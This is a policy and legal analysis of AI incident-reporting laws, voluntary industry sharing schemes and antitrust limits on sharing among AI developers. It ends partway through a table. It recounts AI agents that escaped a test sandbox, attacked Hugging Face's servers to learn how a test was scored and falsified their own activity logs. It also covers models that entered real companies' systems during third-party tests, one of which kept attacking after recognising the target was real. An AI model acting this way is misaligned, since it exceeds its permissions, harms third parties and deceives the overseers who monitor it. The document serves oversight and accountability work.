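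Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. They must report without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

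The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition also requires harm, so it leaves out most near misses. But the harm can be far smaller than in California's clause on catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's cyberattack cost a company $5 million in repairs and injured nobody. A European regulator could reasonably call that serious harm to property, although it is 0.5% of the amount California requires for a catastrophe.

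The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for incident reports. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. Under the Code's incident commitment, a developer sends its first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

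The Code also asks for much more than California does, including the chain of events, the model involved, a root cause analysis and any safeguard failures. If the developer's monitoring has revealed connected near misses, the report should include the pattern. Another developer would need these details, but Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information and trade secrets. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry.

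| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Near misses | Only some deception of the developer | Same as California | Closely follows California | Not by themselves; the Code asks for connected ones |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
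| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General and emergency management agency | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records law | Exempt from records law | Exempt from records law | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Duty to tell other developers | None | None, though the office may consider rules on sharing | None in the bill's summary | None |

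### The Hugging Face event

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that other developers use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' cybersecurity skills. The test used agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, around 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face's servers. They also falsified parts of their own activity logs.

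Mission Local describes the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

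### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local's account does not record which words of the statute he relied on.

Three of the four clauses are fairly easy to rule out. The clause on loss of control does not apply because, although the agents escaped OpenAI's control, there are no reports that anyone died or was injured. The clause on model weights does not apply for the same reason, regardless of what the agents had access to at Hugging Face.

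The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. But nobody has suggested that the event caused $1 billion of damage. OpenAI could argue that a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when a catastrophe happens, and that is the most natural reading of the words.

The deception clause is much harder to dismiss. Falsifying activity logs is a deceptive technique, and if OpenAI used those logs to monitor the agents, the agents used it against the developer's monitoring. The exception for evaluations covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here is deceiving the developer. A cybersecurity test is designed to elicit hacking, so the exception should not apply unless OpenAI also designed the test to see whether agents would hide their activity.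 Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which implies a broader exclusion than the statute contains.

The dispute would therefore be about whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents attacked one company for a narrow purpose and came nowhere near killing 50 people. However, hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack that their developer had not authorised, and some of the evidence in the developer's logs was false. A similar failure involving a hospital network or a power company could be far worse. The statute does not specify how large an increase is material or what to compare it with, so officials could reasonably have reached either conclusion.

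Snow's statement may not settle the question. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, and only he can bring a case for failing to report. A judge would then have to interpret the clause independently. An OpenAI employee who manages the risk of such incidents could also report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation.

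The office has defended the threshold, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, which AI companies suffer like any other business, but the Hugging Face event was an attack by a developer's own models. Without the late amendment requiring an injury, the event would probably have been reportable as a loss of control. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

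If the deception clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. A judge might choose an earlier discovery date, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, although irregular activity is not necessarily a critical safety incident. Either way, the report would have been confidential and other developers would have had no right to see it, so they had already learned more from Hugging Face on 16 July than they would have from OpenAI's report.

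The same argument would arise under New York's law because its definition is identical. An event discovered on the same date in July 2027 would have to be reported by 23 July, and New York's office could interpret the deception clause differently from California's. The same question would probably arise in Illinois, with the same three-day deadline.

### Why OpenAI notified the European authorities

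GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack. This is unsurprising, because the European rules do not require $1 billion of damage or a physical injury, and the Code specifically includes cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a developer should report within five days. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. That finding would have been enough to start the five-day period, so the first report would have been due by 25 July.

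It is less certain whether the Act itself required a report. Its list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches, so the attack would have to fit another item, such as serious harm to Hugging Face's property or, if the agents had obtained personal data, a breach of data protection obligations. OpenAI's notification does not show that it accepted that the attack was a "serious incident" in the legal sense, because the Code can ask more of its signatories than the Act does, and a company may notify a regulator as a precaution.

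Because the agents were under test, it is also unclear whether the Act applies. Its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and OpenAI might argue that they do not cover a model it has not released. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports a wider reading because it refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. A recital helps a court interpret the law but does not itself create a duty. SB 53 is clearer because it applies from the start of training and requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

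OpenAI faced little financial risk from a fine in California or the EU. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the European Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026, after the attack. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so developers have a much stronger financial reason to notify the EU of doubtful cases in future.

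### How other developers learned of the event

Other developers learned about the attack from Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's own publications and the outside investigators OpenAI allowed in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings in late August. OpenAI limited their work to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and corrected the problem.

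Another developer could read about how the agents behaved and check its own models for similar behaviour. It would learn less about which safeguards had failed and whether OpenAI's corrections worked, which it would also want to know. GovAI accepts that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but thinks their narrow scope left important questions unanswered.

A developer could also refuse to allow any investigation, because none of the incident laws described here requires an independent inquiry into a particular event. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. GovAI and others want the laws to include near misses.

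### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack became public within days, partly because the victim noticed it. In another case, OpenAI learned in August 2026 of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

Even the shortest possible delay was longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow, or the five days that the European Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. It would also have exceeded California's 15 days if OpenAI had learned of the access before 26 August. But these deadlines apply only to an incident that meets the relevant definition. The portal access injured nobody, so it would be hard to fit within California's definition for the same reasons as the attack on Hugging Face.

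More importantly, reports filed on time would not have gone to Australia. A report under California's law would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the US federal government but has no express power to send them to foreign governments. A report under EU law would have gone to the AI Office. The laws are designed to inform the government that regulates the developer, and they do not generally require the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

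Australia's privacy legislation may fill part of this gap, because it can require an organisation to notify people about a serious breach of the personal information it holds. But that duty would fall mainly on whoever held the Medicare information, and an agency cannot notify anyone about a breach it has not discovered. The developer may be the only one who knows about such a breach, just as a hospital may be the only one who knows that an infusion pump froze.

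### The federal bills

The United States has no general federal law on AI incidents. By December 2026, Congress had several proposals before it but had enacted none.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a joint bill by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The description mentions no requirement for developers or the government to tell other developers about an incident.

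The revision would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state's 72-hour deadline might therefore remain in force if the federal deadline were longer, but judges would have to decide how to compare laws that are stricter in different ways. For example, a federal law might cover more incidents than New York's but give developers longer to report them.

A federal law could also reduce the information California receives. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule does not require reports to the state. California's annual summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so incidents reported only to the federal government could be left out. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers who use the federal alternative to send its office a copy at the same time.

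Two other proposals are Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act and Warner's Secure AI Development Act. Their usefulness to other developers would depend on who receives the reports and what the recipient must do with them. A duty to report to a federal agency would not be enough to ensure that other developers are warned, because the agency could withhold the report under the same kind of discretion that protected the NRC. In a separate 2024 bill, Warner proposed a public database of voluntarily reported AI incidents. Other developers could have searched it, but nobody would have had to warn them.

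Congress was also considering an antitrust bill on whether developers may share safety information, rather than whether they must. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

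## Sharing incidents with competing AI developers

The AI incident laws do not entitle a developer to see a competitor's report, so private sharing between developers depends on agreement. Six large AI companies have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025, and in August 2026 a wider group of technology companies proposed a voluntary reporting system with deadlines. Companies that share incidents must also comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and some AI companies have asked for an exemption.

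### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI developers founded in 2023, announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

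Members may share three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functions. One example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share the attackers' methods and who they might be.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and "model autonomy".

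The agreement also lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including testing models, improving safeguards, monitoring for unusual behaviour, planning for incidents and repairing security gaps in a company's own systems. A company could train its own model to resist a jailbreak reported by a rival, but could not use the jailbreak in a sales pitch. This limit is hard to enforce because engineers who read about a rival's unreleased model cannot forget what they learned when they plan their own products.

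The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would fit the third category, which covers offensive cyberattacks and autonomy. None of the categories requires harm, so the agreement covers many near misses that California's law leaves out. It is less clear whether the agreement covers the weakness in OpenAI's test environment that let the agents reach the internet, because the categories concern models rather than the systems around them. But members may use shared information to repair their own systems, so excluding that weakness would make little sense.

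The agreement allowed OpenAI to tell the other five members about the attack but did not require it to. The Forum's published terms set no deadline and do not require members to report any particular event. Hugging Face, the victim, is not a member, so the agreement gave it no right to a warning.

About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

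The update does not give the number of exchanges or describe any incident in which one company's warning prevented a failure at another. The Forum depends on the companies' support and has an interest in presenting the agreement as a success. Its claims are plausible, since a company can easily test a rival's jailbreak on its own model, but outsiders cannot check them. The claims also predate the Hugging Face attack, so they do not show whether a member would promptly disclose an embarrassing failure of its own.

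The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator. For example, Lucius Cartin suggested in a memo at Babcock & Wilcox that the company withhold information from Toledo Edison because the utility would have had to report it. California's law largely avoids this problem, because a developer has to report only incidents that involve its own models. But a message to competitors could later help prove when the sender discovered an incident, and so whether it reported on time.

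### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be more demanding. Nvidia, Hugging Face, Cisco and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, drafted it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for public comment on 4 August. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. Its governance is supposed to be independent, so that no single company or part of the industry controls its findings.

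According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. A company could not avoid reporting by saying that its agents believed they were in a simulation, which is a likely excuse when a test goes wrong. It would have to preserve the evidence, including the agents' prompts, permissions and use of software tools.

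The table applies the draft's deadlines to the Hugging Face attack, assuming OpenAI had been a member and the deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Cybersecurity Dive is the source for the 72-hour deadline.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible | 20 July or soon after |
| Notify customers | 72 hours | 23 July |
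| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 24 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 19 August |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

The duty to warn affected organisations would fill a gap in the AI incident laws. Under SAFE, OpenAI would have had to tell the operator of the Australian Medicare portal as soon as possible, even though the operator was in another country.

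Other developers would get the public version of the report, if there was one, and any recommendations that SAFE drew from the case, but they would not automatically receive the confidential version. The Linux Foundation says the recommendations could include reusable tests and rules for detecting a fault. A test that a developer could run on its own model would be more useful than a yearly count of incidents, but the developer might have to wait for it until SAFE had seen the same failure several times.

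SAFE's supporters compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software that runs an agent and records its actions is like an aircraft's flight recorder. These are different aviation systems. Accident investigators analyse flight recorders, while NASA's system relies on voluntary reports from pilots and others. Pilots file these reports partly because the Federal Aviation Administration has promised them some leniency.

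SAFE offers no equivalent protection because, as a private project, it cannot promise that a regulator will waive a penalty or that a court will keep a report out of a lawsuit. A member that followed the draft would write down what went wrong within days and keep the evidence, and an injured party's lawyers could then ask a judge for both. They could seek the company's internal records anyway, but a prompt report to SAFE might give them a convenient summary. The draft would also let government agencies take part as observers, without control, which could worry a company's lawyers too.

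An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" to SAFE, but Nvidia helped write the proposal, and supporting a draft doesn't commit anyone to report anything. At the beginning of September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) also described it as a proposal.

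### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this to mean only unreasonable restraints, because almost every contract restrains trade to some extent. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

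Violations can be expensive. The Justice Department can prosecute companies and individuals, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

Competitors can break section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging information that helps them avoid competing. In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), 365 hardwood producers sent their trade association detailed reports on sales, stocks and production. The association circulated the reports and urged members not to overproduce. The Supreme Court held the plan illegal. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States*, the Court allowed flooring makers to share average costs and summaries of past sales because they also made the figures public and did not discuss future prices.

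The Supreme Court said in a 1978 case about plasterboard makers that exchanging information is not illegal per se, because it can make a market more competitive. Judges therefore look at what the companies exchanged and what kind of market they are in. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, the Second Circuit was more suspicious of current or future data than of old data, of figures for individual companies than of averages, and of private exchanges than of published ones.

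An AI incident report has several of the features that worried the court. It is recent, it concerns one company, and only a few competitors may see it. The industry also has few leading developers, which makes coordination easier. But these features matter because they can help companies predict one another's prices, wages or output. A description of how a model bypassed its monitoring usually does not help companies predict them.

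### A fault report and an agreement to slow down

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can switch off the software that records its actions, and tells its competitors how the model did this and how to detect it. Each competitor checks its own models and decides for itself what to do. The exchange probably improves their products, and a court applying the rule of reason would have little harm to weigh against that benefit.

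If the developer adds to the report that it will delay the model's release until March, it reveals a commercial plan. A competitor that had been hurrying to release its own model might slow down. Competitors do not need the date to look for the fault, so a careful lawyer would remove the date from the report.

If the companies then agree that nobody will release a model with this ability before March, they have agreed to limit what they sell. Defending the delay as a safety measure would be similar to an argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it feared that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

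The antitrust distinction is between helping each company make a safer decision and making the decision jointly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places incident reports close to ordinary cybersecurity sharing. It places discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of development nearer the legal limit, although any company may slow the development of its own models.

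Carmakers have crossed that limit while cooperating on a public benefit. In 1969 the US government sued the main American manufacturers, alleging that they had used an agreement to work together on pollution controls to delay installing them. The manufacturers settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The Commission did not object to other parts of their technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

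Companies can also break the law by using a sharing arrangement to exclude rivals. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court upheld an order against rules that let newspapers in a news-sharing association keep out their local competitors. The Forum's six members are free to start with a small group. But if their shared warnings became essential to building a safe model, a smaller developer that could not get them would have a stronger complaint. The Forum says it plans to include other frontier developers, which would reduce this risk and warn more companies that might have the same fault.

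### Current guidance

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They contrasted such information with prices, costs and business plans.

The Justice Department had already applied this reasoning to power companies. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, asked about a plan to exchange information on cybersecurity, and the department replied that it did not intend to challenge it. An AI company or a body such as the Forum could request the same kind of answer, called a business review letter, by describing exactly who would share what. The department would then state whether it currently intended to sue.

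In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested in September 2026 that existing law leaves room for safety coordination. He told the frontier developers that if they had a concern, "they would get a meeting". According to Mondaq, the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

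Agency guidance shows companies when the agencies are likely to sue, and judges may find it persuasive, but states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

**The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** goes further by creating an antitrust exemption. Private companies can exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The Act still does not allow them to fix prices, organise a boycott or exchange plans for future competition.

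Parts of an AI incident report could qualify under the Act. A description of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers would help other companies block a similar attack. A model's tendency to deceive its developer is harder to fit under the Act if no computer system is under attack.

The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. The exemption covers exchanges after that date only if Congress has extended the Act again. Exchanges that took place while the Act was in force keep their protection, and the 2014 statement does not depend on the Act.

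### Whether developers need an exemption

The debate in 2026 often mixed together two requests for antitrust relief. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety measures, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown of development. OpenAI has said that companies can hold safety talks without a waiver.

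FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. He was suggesting that large companies could use safety rules to hinder smaller ones while an antitrust exemption protected their own cooperation.

His objection is persuasive against a joint slowdown, which would let today's leading companies decide together how fast anyone had to compete. It is much weaker against an exemption for fault reports, as long as smaller developers can receive them too. A start-up gains from learning about a dangerous flaw that a larger company has already found.

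Two former enforcers from the Biden administration also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found almost no support for a special antitrust exemption, though most respondents wanted guidance from the agencies. But the Chamber asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers are weak evidence about a narrower exemption for incident reports.

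*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. A company may avoid a lawful exchange if its lawyers cannot rule out an expensive lawsuit. The company that sends a warning bears all the legal risk, while other companies and the public get most of the benefit.

This fear does not seem to stop all sharing. The Forum's members have exchanged information about vulnerabilities since 2025 without a special exemption, under terms worked out with their lawyers. But outsiders do not know what the lawyers made them leave out, so this does not show that existing law permits sharing everything another developer would need.

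Companies also have existing routes to partial protection. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* compares two:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies, and it limits the damages they can face. It would suit a joint project to test models better than an informal warning between competitors.
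- Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a stronger defence for voluntary agreements that the President initiates. The Attorney General must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would work. The second Trump administration has used it for munitions and nuclear energy.

Section 708 would be a cumbersome way to protect a single incident report, because the government ordinarily has to publish the agreement and hold public meetings before it takes effect. The section could support a permanent exchange of reports, but only if the President wanted one.

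### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Their best chance of passing it in 2026 was the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as essential and often uses to pass unrelated measures. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured the exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

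The exemption had not become law by the start of December. The House and Senate must pass the same text of the defense bill, and either chamber can insist on removing a provision. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers were still pressing for additions to the year-end bill, including tighter controls on chip exports. If the final text omits the exemption and Congress does not pass it separately, the proposal will lapse in early January with the other pending AI bills.

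An exemption would only permit companies to share. OpenAI could still have kept the details of the Hugging Face attack from its competitors, just as it can under the Forum's agreement. The bill would remove one reason not to share, but a company would still have to consider lawsuits, investigations, its reputation and its trade secrets.

### Common standards

A standards body could pass on the lesson of an incident without passing on the report. If several developers' agents escaped from test environments in the same way, the body could specify how to isolate a test. A developer that followed the standard would benefit even without knowing whose agents had escaped. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have planned a standards body of their own.

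The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also commits its signatories, which include those three companies, to meet regularly and set safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks: controls on the models, internal teams that verify those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of each company's board. None requires a company to tell competitors about an incident. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and signing it at the White House did not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

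Safety standards can exclude competitors as well as protect the public. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. The Supreme Court held that the steel pipe makers could be liable under antitrust law. AI companies that set safety standards could reduce this risk by giving smaller developers a vote and publishing the technical reasons for each standard. Other developers would also learn more from those reasons about the failures behind the standard.

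## Writing duties to share for frontier AI developers

A legislature that wants developers to share incident reports must first define who runs "the same technology". This is simple in aviation, because anyone can find out which airlines fly the 737 MAX. In AI, the fault may be in a model, the software around it, or a test that several developers bought from one contractor, and each kind of fault affects a different set of companies.

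### Who shares the fault

A bank and a hospital that pay to use the same version of a model resemble two airlines with the same aircraft. The manufacturer's post-sale duty to warn fits this case best, because the developer has an account for every customer and can write to all of them in a day. But a developer that runs the model itself can also correct it for everyone at once, which an aircraft manufacturer cannot do, and may therefore see no need for a warning. A customer whose AI agent did damage before the correction still needs a notice so that it can check its own records.

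Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, modify and run the model. The developer cannot correct those copies and does not know who has them. Its position is like that of McMillan Electric, which had no duty to warn the owners of ventilators containing its motors because it could not trace those owners. But the developer can post a warning on the page where people download the weights. This takes almost no effort, so a court might more readily excuse a developer for not writing to each holder than for giving no warning at all. The analogy to McMillan is weaker for modified copies, because retraining may have removed the fault or made it worse.

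Cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models may have the only list of the customers who use a model through them. A cloud host that receives a warning is in a similar position to Hughes, the helicopter manufacturer that failed to forward repair instructions for another company's engine. Customers may also report a fault to the host first, so the host should have to tell the developer, as a hospital must tell a device manufacturer about an injury. However, a host may be less able than a hospital to observe what happened, because its contracts may forbid it to look at what customers do with the model.

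Existing law is harder to apply to rival developers, because they sell different models and the post-sale duty covers only harm from a company's own products. But rivals may use the same training method, software tool or testing contractor. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, deals with this problem by sending a report on one valve to every plant. The NRC's Part 21 is also a useful precedent for contractors, because it requires a supplier that cannot evaluate a possible defect to inform its customers within five working days. Both precedents work less well for a training method that three companies developed independently. No supplier has a list of who uses it, so only a notice to all developers would reliably reach those companies.

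*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues in general terms that reports should also go to rivals, because a developer that learns of a new risk from another company can revise its own safety rules before it meets the same problem.

### Whether AI software is a product

The post-sale duty in section 10 of the Restatement applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm used in New Jersey's bail decisions was not a product under the state's liability statute. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself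 after long conversations with a chatbot. The ruling came early in the case, which later settled, so no appeal court reviewed it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. But only individuals can claim under it, so a rival developer or a company that a model had hacked could not.

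An American customer can also argue that the developer was negligent, whether or not the model is a product. A statute can avoid that question by imposing the duty to share on whoever develops, hosts or tests a frontier model.

### The incidents in Irregular's tests

Irregular is an Israeli company that tests new models for leading developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during Irregular's cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration error gave the models access. In several cases, the fictional company that a model had to attack shared its name with a real one.

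- April: The earliest of three Anthropic incidents took place, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- May: Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face.
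- 23 July: In response, Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. It stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next.
- 27 July: Anthropic told Irregular and tried to tell the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.
- 29 July: Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models, as OpenAI (2026) recounted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Irregular also mentioned related incidents at other developers.
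- 30 July: Anthropic published its account, which named Irregular. OpenAI followed on 4 August.
- 5 August: Meta confirmed an incident and named Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Meta had learned of it from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.
- 18 September: Google confirmed its incidents after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Irregular said the same day that all four companies' incidents were part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July.

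*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May and reports that Irregular told all four developers. Anthropic's account is more reliable on both points, because Anthropic had the records and found the problem itself. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection before the July review.

A duty to share could not have protected Google in May, because nobody had yet noticed what happened in April. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have checked the records more thoroughly. But the events were rare, involving six of Anthropic's runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that they usually happened late in a simulation, after hundreds of steps. A statute on sharing therefore also needs a duty to monitor tests, or developers will have little to share.

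By the end of July all four developers knew, but outsiders did not know how many companies were involved. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether any other clients had been affected. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Irregular's website already listed Google as a customer. Irregular published its own account in mid-August, before Google had commented publicly, and wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers".

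Constantin is largely right that one supplier's mistake caused the affair, rather than four developers losing control of four models, but the models did not all behave alike. One of Anthropic's models kept attacking after it recognised that a target was real, while a newer one stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. A contractor can tell its customers that a test was open to the internet, but rival developers also need to know how each model responded, and perhaps only its developer can explain that.

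### Whom a duty would have alerted

| Rule | Who would have received an alert | When |
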